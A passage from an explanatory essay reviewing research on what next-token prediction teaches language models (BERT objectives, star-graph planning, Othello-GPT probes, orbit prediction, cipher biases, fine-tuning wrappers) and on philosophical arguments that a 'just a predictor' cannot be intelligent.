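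The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. The share of school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent. The improvement on a programming test was not statistically significant. The best level of complexity also depended on what the model trained on next. Training on code benefited most from fairly regular automata, while training on web text and mathematics benefited from less predictable ones, so no single level may be best for intelligence in general. The largest model trained on 98 billion tokens of text, far fewer than current commercial models, and text still made up nearly all of its training. Lee and colleagues leave open whether synthetic data like this could replace text.

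Both experiments changed the data. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, kept the data as well as the architecture and changed what the network had to predict. They trained copies of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, on the same books and Wikipedia articles with five objectives:

- Hidden word: predict a word that the experimenters have masked.
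- Altered words: detect which words they have shuffled or replaced.
- First character: predict only the first character of the masked word.
- Character sum: add up the numerical codes of the masked word's characters, and predict the remainder after dividing by 5.
- Random label: predict a number from 0 to 4 that the experimenters assigned at random.

The table shows the average score after further training on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and the accuracy of small classifiers at predicting two grammatical properties from the network's internal lists of numbers. The last row is for an untrained BERT, whose results Alajrami and Aletras quote from earlier work.

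| Objective | GLUE average | Verb tense | Two words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 79.8 | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Altered words | 79.8 | 87.8% | 91.3% |
| First character | 76.7 | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Character sum | 75.2 | 88.7% | 82.7% |
| Random label | 56.4 | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Untrained | – | 63.8% | 50.1% |

Predicting the character sum worked nearly as well as predicting the hidden word. Alajrami and Aletras had expected it to teach the network little about language, because a person could hardly guess how the label relates to the sentence. They suggest that the data and the network's size may matter more than the objective.

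Another reading is that the character sum only looks like a meaningless target, since the network can't predict it without some idea of which word is missing. If "dog" and "fox" are the only words that fit, the best prediction puts all the probability on their remainders. The objective therefore requires much the same knowledge of language as predicting the word does, though each example provides less information, at most log₂ 5 or about 2.3 bits. The random label, like the coin flips, has a best loss that no amount of knowledge can improve. Here that loss is log₂ 5 bits, and the network can reach it by giving all five labels equal scores. The random label was the only objective that did badly in every case.

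On this reading, the experiment supports causal dependence, but what matters is what a network must know to do well, not how sensible the target looks. The size of the collapse is uncertain. In two smaller versions of BERT, random labels gave GLUE averages of 69.3 and 68.1, only about 7 points behind the hidden-word objective. The largest network did worst, which is odd, and it may have been harder to train further. GLUE scores also include whatever a network learns during that further training, and the study gives no GLUE score for an untrained network, which would help separate that learning from what the network had learned earlier.

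### How a demanding objective can fail to teach

An objective can also demand an ability that the network never learns in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task to show how this happens. The task uses a star-shaped map, with several paths leading out from a central point and a random number naming each point. The network receives the names of the centre and of a goal at the end of one path, along with a shuffled list of the connections between points. It then has to write out the path from the centre to the goal, one point at a time.

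Only the first step away from the centre is hard, because after that there is just one way forward. A person would work backwards from the goal, since only one path leads from it to the centre. To get the first step right, the network has to trace that path back before it writes anything.

The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the usual way to train a next-token predictor. During training, the network predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it, even if its own predictions for them would have been wrong. Suppose the correct path is 17, 42, 8, 63. To predict 8, the network is given 42, so it only needs to find the connection in the list that begins with 42 and copy the other end. This shortcut works for every step except the first, and it requires no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic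 but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, its loss on the later steps is close to zero and it learns nothing more from them. Only the first step is left for learning to work backwards from the goal. This is hard because the network has to chain several operations together, and one wrong operation makes the result useless. With 10 candidate operations at each of 5 stages, there are 100,000 combinations, and the network gets no credit for getting most of the stages right. Bachmann and Nagarajan formalise this point, assuming among other things that the network has no prior bias towards the right combination.

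Their networks trained on 200,000 maps until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, so the architecture wasn't the cause. To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, the experimenters gave them a random first step. On all but the largest stars, the networks followed the path from there almost without error, whether or not it led to the goal.

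The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, after each of three kinds of training. Path length is the number of points on a path, including the centre.

| Map | Ordinary order | Several tokens at once | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths, length 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths, length 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths, length 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths, length 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
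| 2 paths, length 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In the multi-token remedy, the experimenters replaced the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens, so the network had to predict the whole path from the map alone and could not use the shortcut. In a map with five paths, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later points of the path before the earlier ones, as expected if it was working backwards from the goal. But the remedy failed completely on the two hardest maps, and among networks trained from scratch it worked only for a small transformer on the easiest map.

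The network did much better when it had to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the centre. Each step then required only looking up a connection, and even small networks trained from scratch solved most of the maps. This was still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the failure came from combining that method with an order that puts the hardest decision first. Order also mattered when Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games. Putting the final position before the moves that led to it made the data harder to predict, but the networks extracted more structure from them.

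Addition has a milder form of the same problem. The first digit of an answer may depend on a carry from the last column, as it does in 499 + 501, but people write the first digit first. In an additional experiment on three-digit addition, Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer learned from fewer examples when it predicted all the digits at once, and from fewer still when the answer was written backwards.

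A perfect next-token predictor would give the right first step on the star-shaped maps a probability of 1. The objective rewards planning here, and the reversed runs show that the networks could learn a way to find the path. But they didn't learn to plan ahead, an ability the best predictor would need, because a shortcut removed most of the signal that would have taught them.

How often this happens in ordinary text is less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a network trained on novels would learn to explain plot twists after the fact but not to plan them, though they didn't test this. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 Large, and they acknowledge that a model might solve the maps if its earlier training included worked examples of path-finding.

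## What the objective leaves in a trained model

Two networks can reach the same loss after learning quite different things, so researchers have to examine a network itself to find out what it has learned. They study its activations, the lists of numbers its layers pass along, and look for patterns in its mistakes.

Researchers study activations in two main ways. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact off the activations, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether its output changes as they expect.

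### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so it is hard to tell from a list of past moves which moves are legal next.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in lists of moves from Othello games. The network, Othello-GPT, had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours.

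After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained version. Memorising games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

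*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with a story. You are playing Othello, and an onlooker who can't see the board keeps calling out legal moves. You then find that the onlooker has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your game exactly. You would naturally conclude that the onlooker has been tracking the board and using it to choose moves.

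The probes read the network's activations and predicted whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probe, a small neural network, was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares. Similar probes on the untrained network were wrong about roughly 25 percent, so most of the information came from training rather than from the probe.

The researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black, and then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed, there were 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well for positions that could never arise in a legal game, with an average of 0.06 errors. Such positions never appeared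 in training, so this result is hard to explain unless the network used the stored board to work out the moves.

Simpler linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20 percent of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) corrected this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The earlier probes had been trained to predict whether a disc was black or white, but the network recorded whether it belonged to the player about to move. "Black" means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a weighted sum can't make that switch. When they trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy reached 99.6 percent. They could also change the network's moves by adding a single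 list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe worked even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer.

The objective largely explains these findings. In games of random legal moves, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal one zero, so a network must work out which moves are legal to minimise its loss. Recording discs as "mine" and "yours" also makes sense under this objective, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

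The training data mattered too. Li and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture and loss formula, on games between expert players. They then measured how much altering each square affected each network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves are good.

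The stored board only partly explains how Othello-GPT works. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which shouldn't happen if the network always works out the board first. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares left are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. But changing the stored board still changed the moves in late positions, so the network probably combines several methods.

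### Counting characters to the end of a line

Othello-GPT is a toy model, but researchers at Anthropic found a comparable structure in a commercial language model. To predict text with fixed-width lines well, a model has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Unlike a typist, who can see the edge of the page, the model receives only a sequence of tokens, which vary in length. Suppose the lines are 60 characters wide, the current line has 52 characters, and the next word is "understanding". The space and the word need 14 more characters, so the line has to break before the word. To predict the break correctly, the model needs the length of each token, the number of characters since the last break, the line width, and the length of the next word.

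Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the running count as a position along a curve in its activation space. Different internal features respond to different stretches of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The lengths of successive tokens add up to give the position on the curve. Attention then "twists" the curve so that the model can estimate how far it is from the end of the line.

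Anthropic probably didn't set out to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku to count characters. The model apparently learned to do so because counting helps it predict one kind of token in one kind of text. It also went through post-training, so the study can't show that next-token prediction alone produced the mechanism, but it is hard to see why training on human preferences would have produced it.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

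A network can also predict very well without learning the law behind its data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems:

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would end up closer to Kepler or to Newton.

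Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the true positions. It could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. Newton's law gives the force directly from the masses and the distance, so a network whose internal representations were organised around those quantities should have needed few examples. The predicted forces were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best fitted them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend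 on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simpler predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network could hardly infer the mass from the orbit, which might make the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, so that the network mainly had to learn how force changes with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

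A different explanation is that the network didn't represent distance accurately. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the orbit study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. The embeddings of these tokens start out random, so at first the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the embeddings gave only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. The force between a planet and the sun depends on the distance between them, so a network can't work out the force without an accurate measure of that distance.

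Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied only how many past positions the network could see. The table shows approximately how well, measured by R², a linear probe could recover two kinds of quantity from the activations.

| Positions the network could see | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
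|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. With only two, it can't fit the curve reliably, but it can calculate the next position from the force if the two are close together in time.

Both networks were trained on the same objective, which could be met either by fitting curves or by calculating forces. Which method a network learned depended on how much of the past its design let it use. The network with access to more of the past fitted curves, and it predicted better than the one that calculated forces. This is a reason for caution about Gwern's argument that only true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction. The experiment was simpler than the original, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. Its evidence comes from probes, and it doesn't show that the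 network with access to less of the past could use its representation of force in a new task.

The orbit study's method also gave a less favourable picture of networks trained on Othello. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on 100 labelled examples. Players can reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, so a network that relies on the board should give the same label whichever order it sees. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, and one without pretraining scored 0.708 after the same 100 examples. For telling different boards apart, pretraining lowered the score from 0.843 to 0.624.

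Networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves. The objective may explain this, because two boards with the same legal moves require the same next prediction. They may require different predictions later, but a transformer still has the full list of moves and can work out the difference then.

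These results are compatible with the earlier probe results. The probes show that the board can be read from the activations, and the interventions show that the network uses it to choose legal moves. The random-label test is more demanding, since it measures whether the network also builds on the board when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on heuristics there instead, and cite a 2024 analysis that described Othello-GPT as having learned a "bag of heuristics", or a large collection of narrow rules. The board is accurate enough for choosing moves but of little use for anything else, so "world model" is perhaps too grand a term for it.

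### Traces of next-token prediction in behaviour

One can also reason from the objective to the mistakes a network is likely to make. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this the teleological approach in *Embers of Autoregression*, and compare it to explaining an animal's abilities by the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. For a language model, the problem is to predict the next word of internet text with the means its architecture provides.

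McCoy and colleagues predicted that such a model would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One of their examples is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can decode nonsense as reliably as sense. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, which implies that

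P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as a piece of text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, only the correct answer would fit, and the second factor wouldn't matter. But if it has learned the cipher imperfectly, wrong answers also fit to some degree. Suppose the correct answer is an odd sentence that fits 50 times better than a more natural one, but the natural sentence is 1,000 times more common. Then the model will give the wrong answer 20 times the probability of the correct one.

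To test this, the experimenters took sentences from a news site and made them less likely, first by replacing some words and then by shuffling them. They also compared common tasks with rare tasks of the same difficulty. For example, shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet is a popular way to hide spoilers on internet forums, while shifting by 2 is rare. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model.

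| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-letter shift | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put a list of words in reverse order | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a 13-letter shift | Input | 21% | 11% |

The errors often replaced the correct text with something more familiar. In one coded sentence, GPT-4 turned the made-up name "Annathon" into "Annabeth". Given a remark that something had not been planned, with each letter shifted 12 places in the alphabet, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

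McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible. They mostly asked for direct answers, although they knew that asking a model to work step by step can greatly raise its accuracy. The gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers is still striking, since the same procedure solves both.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from next-token prediction in particular. Any system that learns from examples will probably do worse on tasks it has rarely seen, whatever its objective. A person decoding a message by hand might also find a sensible sentence easier, because they can guess the end of a word from its beginning. The sensitivity to likely answers is most closely connected to the objective, which directly trains a model to give common text a high probability.

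### What training for reasoning changed

If these weaknesses come from next-token prediction, training a model for something else should reduce them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, let researchers test this. During post-training, OpenAI rewarded the model for solving reasoning problems, and it learned to write out a long series of steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of their tests on an early version of o1.

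For o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 percent. But a difference can be hard to see when scores are near perfect, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12, except when the answers were very likely sentences.

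The likelihood of the answer still affected accuracy. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller than it was for GPT-4. o1 also tended to write more reasoning before reaching an unlikely answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the same bias can enter the reasoning steps, because the model generates them by prediction too. It might also enter when the model chooses between several lines of reasoning, if it rates the more ordinary answer as more plausible.

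So post-training made the model more accurate and flexible without removing every trace of pretraining. The cipher scores are out of date, since reasoning models have improved greatly since 2024. A current model might well decode every message correctly, but this would not show that the bias had gone, because on the easier tasks o1's bias was visible only in the amount of reasoning it needed.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues expected training on next-word prediction to shape a model more than later training does, partly because the first stage lasted much longer. This is less certain now that developers put more effort into post-training. The researchers' general method still applies, as long as one considers everything a model was trained to do and not just the first stage.

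### Abilities that survive later training

Post-training can also make a model stop doing something. Suppose engineers train the text model further on the constant model's objective, until it also prints "A" for every input. The outputs of this muted model would be identical to the constant model's. Has the muted model lost its abilities, or does it still have them but no longer use them?

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies this question in small transformers. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually with smaller steps. The paper defines a network as having an ability if a simple linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answers, whether or not the network ever outputs them. This definition makes the question testable, though someone who thinks an ability has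 to show in behaviour would reject it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to count how often a letter occurs in a string. Nearly all of the examples involved counting a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using only strings that contained one more b than a. The network could therefore use a shortcut, which was to keep counting a's and add one. After fine-tuning, it did well on strings of this kind and badly on others, as one would expect if it had used the shortcut.

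The network no longer gave the number of a's when asked. But when Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 of its neurons, it could count a's again, and its performance on b's fell. They call such a small addition a wrapper, because it changes the output while leaving the original ability in place. Removing so few neurons could hardly teach a network to count, so the ability must already have been there, even though the researchers chose the neurons whose removal would most improve the counting of a's.

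The wrappers were clearest when the learning rate in fine-tuning was a hundredth of its value in pretraining. When it was a tenth, fine-tuning sometimes damaged the original ability, and the ability was harder to detect with probes. The results therefore show that an ability can survive later training, but not that it always will.

The researchers also tested networks that wrote simple children's stories. Using different methods and learning rates, they fine-tuned six versions to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they took a network whose pretraining data contained no twists and trained it to write them too. The table shows the share of stories that another language model classified as having a twist.

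| Network | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six versions trained to stop writing twists | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Network with no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All six versions were ahead of the comparison network after 30 steps, but the figures are noisy, and some of the methods had hardly suppressed the twists. By 3,000 steps the comparison network wrote twists as often as they did, although its loss on stories with twists never became as low. Jain and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may survive in the same way, and that someone who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally bring them back.

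None of these experiments trained a network to print a single symbol, but we can roughly predict what would happen. Training would make large updates at first and almost none once the network gave "A" a probability close to 1. Changing only a few weights, such as those in the final normalisation step, could be enough to reach that probability, so the rest would need little change. After a short period of such training, the text model would probably retain most of what it had learned.

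The constant model has nothing similar to recover, because it started from random weights and its training also almost stopped once it printed "A" reliably. If engineers trained both networks on ordinary text for a few hundred steps, the muted model should improve very quickly, while the constant model would have to learn the language from the beginning, much like the untrained model.

The difference might not last if training on "A" went on long enough, because the muted model could have little left to revive. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step unless the gradient of the loss offsets it. With a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay setting of 0.1, a common form of weight decay reduces a weight that no longer affects the loss to about 55 percent of its size after 10,000 steps, and to less than 0.3 percent after 100,000.

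## The argument that a next-token predictor cannot be intelligent

People often dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors. Written out in full, the argument might run like this:

1. The builders trained the system only to predict the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is a simple objective.
3. Training on a simple objective produces only a simple system.
4. A simple system is not intelligent.

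Therefore, the system is not intelligent.

Critics rarely state all four premises, but some come close. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite David Leslie, who wrote that these models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". They read him as inferring from the simple training objective that the models lack basic capacities such as a grasp of meaning.

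Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call such dismissals "Justaism", a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They object that people who call a model "just a" predictor often don't specify which capacity it lacks, or why a predictor couldn't have it. They also discuss the claim that a language model is "just a machine", which would apply to any computer, whatever its training objective. They argue only that the dismissal needs support, not that language models think. The four premises are an attempt to provide that support.

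### Trained only to predict

The first premise is true of the text model by definition, but post-training makes it false of current chatbots. Hussain and colleagues accept this, but note that pretraining still used the vast majority of the data and computing power in 2025. Keller and Eisenmann credit post-training with part of the recent progress in language models, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

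Many products also connect the model to other software. Lin describes GeneGPT, a language model that can query online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT's extra ability came from the system around the predictor.

A critic can reply that all this only adjusts a machine that still works by prediction. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan defends something like this reply in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a pretrained model might continue with a compliment or an insult. After training on the preferences of raters who favour neutral answers, it might write "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks this training only slightly changes the model's task,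 which is now to predict the words most likely to come next among those that users and raters would approve of.

This is a fair description of training for tone. It is less convincing for training on checkable rewards, which make a solution more likely because it is correct, even if people would be unlikely to write it.

Shanahan also describes a thought experiment that counts against the argument. Suppose an astronomical number of raters trained a network from scratch using only rewards. The network would produce random tokens at first, but the raters could reward the occasional "he said" or "the cat", then longer phrases, and eventually whole sentences. After an absurdly long time, the network might have much the same abilities as a conventional language model. Shanahan concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that produced it.

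This network would give each possible next token a probability even though nobody would have trained it to predict text. "Next-token predictor" can therefore describe either a training objective or a form of output. The constant model, the text model and a commercial chatbot all have the same form of output, so this form can't be what makes a system unintelligent.

### Two meanings of "simple"

Next-token prediction is "simple" or "trivial" to state, but it is not easy to do well. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2022 finding that language models are better than people at predicting the next token of web text. They suggest that the models may have an advantage because they store more general knowledge, but a task that people do worse than a huge network is still hardly easy.

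The argument works only if "simple" means the same thing throughout. An objective that is easy to satisfy may well produce a simple system, as it does with the constant model, but one that is short to state and hard to satisfy need not. "Checkmate your opponent" is short to state, yet people have spent centuries studying how to do it.

The same problem affects the premise that a simple system is not intelligent. One sentence can fully describe what the constant model does, but no one can describe the text model so briefly. The program that trained the text model may be short, but it doesn't fully describe the resulting network, because the same program would have produced a different network from different data. Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating cognition as either present at a human level or absent altogether. A fairly simple system might have a little intelligence.

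### The analogy with evolution

Hussain and colleagues joke that if simple objectives produced only simple systems, people would be "just next-child producers", because natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to pass on their genes. Keller and Eisenmann make the same comparison. Staying alive and reproducing are simple objectives, but they led animals to pursue more complicated ones, such as defending a territory or forming social bonds. These are called instrumental objectives because they serve a further one.

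Natural selection produced human intelligence, and that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that simple objectives produce only simple systems. It doesn't show that next-token prediction produces intelligent ones, because natural selection also produced bacteria, which reproduce extremely well without intelligence.

The analogy has other weaknesses, some of which Hussain and colleagues concede. The environment in which people evolved may have been richer than a collection of online text. Our ancestors also had complex nervous systems and competed for resources. These differences might have led to instrumental objectives that improve cognition more than any that next-token prediction encourages. Competition seems especially important, because rivals evolve too, so the standard keeps rising, while the training text stays the same.

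Hussain and colleagues reply that a network might acquire useful instrumental objectives in another way. The people who wrote most of the text had aims, so a network that models those aims can predict the text better. Knowing that a defence lawyer wants an acquittal, for example, makes the lawyer's closing speech easier to predict. This is a good reason to expect a network to represent human aims, but representing an aim is different from having it, since a detective can work out what a burglar wants without wanting it.

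Natural selection and gradient descent also shape different things. Natural selection shaped the human genome, which is too small to contain everything a person knows. People learn most of what they know during their lives. Gradient descent directly sets the weights that hold a network's knowledge, so it is more like learning than like evolution.

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to correct for this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by separating several levels, which the table summarises.

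| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learning process | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies seeking profit |
| What the learner is trained to predict | The next input from the senses | The next token |
| What it learns | A model of the world and ways of thinking | A model of the world and ways of thinking |
| How it stores what it learns | Strange patterns of activity in brain cells | Strange patterns in activations |

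Alexander argues that the closest human counterpart to next-token prediction is predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will report and correcting its mistakes. A child learns to add partly because adding helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But someone doing a sum isn't thinking about predicting the teacher, or about having children, even though prediction and evolution shaped the brain doing the sum. He says critics who call a model "just" a predictor confuse the process that shaped its thinking with the thinking itself. One of his examples is the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, which is nothing like a list of which token usually follows which.

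Alexander relies more on predictive coding than he needs to. If it turned out to be a poor theory of the brain, people would no longer be an example of an input predictor that thinks. Even then, training for one thing can produce a system that works by doing something else, as Othello-GPT does when it uses a stored board to predict moves. He also admits that the popular comparison with reproduction mixes up two of his levels, though he thinks it may be easier to teach.

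He expects differences between human and machine thinking to come from what each learned to predict, so in his view how a system thinks still depends causally on its objective.

### What the word "just" leaves out

Some critics would skip the premises about simplicity and argue that a language model can't be thinking because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of inference the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can produce harmony. Similarly, a brain is a collection of cells that fire, but we don't conclude that it can't think.

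The inference is valid if combined with evidence that a system of the kind described could not have the ability in question. For example, the constant model can't translate, because it gives the same output for every input and translation requires different outputs for different inputs. Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't rule out translation in this way. Millière and Buckner conclude that a model's architecture and objective are often not enough to settle what it can do, and that researchers also have to study the trained model's behaviour and internal workings.

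Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that anyone who wants a deflating description of a language model could go further and call it a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic. They think "predictor" is a better description because training optimised the arithmetic for prediction. But if optimisation can justify calling the model a predictor, later optimisation can justify another description.

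They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer, after children started playing with it, added colours and moulds and sold it as one. WD-40 began as a spray for displacing water from machine parts, and many people now use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer because, as far as they can tell, the company hasn't changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. They compare chatbots to Play-Doh because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice.

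This argument does not help the text model, which has had no further training. A clever prompt might get good answers from it, but on this view that would be like oiling a hinge with WD-40, which wasn't designed for the job. WD-40 does lubricate hinges, though, so the classification tells us little about ability. A network could be "just a predictor" according to its design history and still be good at reasoning. The muted model raises the opposite problem, because its latest training gave it the function of printing "A" but perhaps left most of its abilities intact. The argument is therefore better at showing what a system is for than how intelligent it is.

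Their other argument concerns explanation. They compare "just a next-token predictor" with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams and Richard Dawkins made famous. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues object that genes have to work together in a genome, and that a gene can come into conflict with the genome. For example, a "selfish" genetic element may spread by copying itself many times even though the copies disrupt the genome. To understand what happens, a biologist has to consider selection on both the genome and the element.

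In the same way, next-token prediction explains how a language model assembles a paragraph but not how the paragraph gets its organisation. Suppose one model can answer questions about baseball and another can give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. Grzankowski and colleagues think the explanation must include the network of associations each model has learned.

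The training data partly explain the difference, as a critic could point out, because one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking. But the data don't explain how either model uses what it learned. The comparison with biology is also looser than Grzankowski and colleagues suggest. They describe next-token training as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds. In pretraining, the network doesn't need to try responses, because the text already supplies the correct token.

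Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that language models are intelligent, because unintelligent systems can also need a higher-level description. Meteorologists, for example, explain the weather in terms of fronts and storms because they can't explain it by listing the movements of individual molecules.

### Better arguments for scepticism

Sceptics have stronger arguments that don't depend on the objective being simple, and some of these don't concern the objective at all. One way to tell whether an objection concerns the objective is to imagine changing the objective, the data or the mechanism while keeping the other two fixed, and to ask which change would answer it.

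Shanahan advises readers to keep in mind what the system actually does. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model replies "Neil Armstrong". In an important sense, Shanahan says, the question was which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He compares this with "Twinkle, twinkle". A model may predict that "little" comes next, but there is no such fact as "twinkle twinkle little" for it to know. Likewise, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

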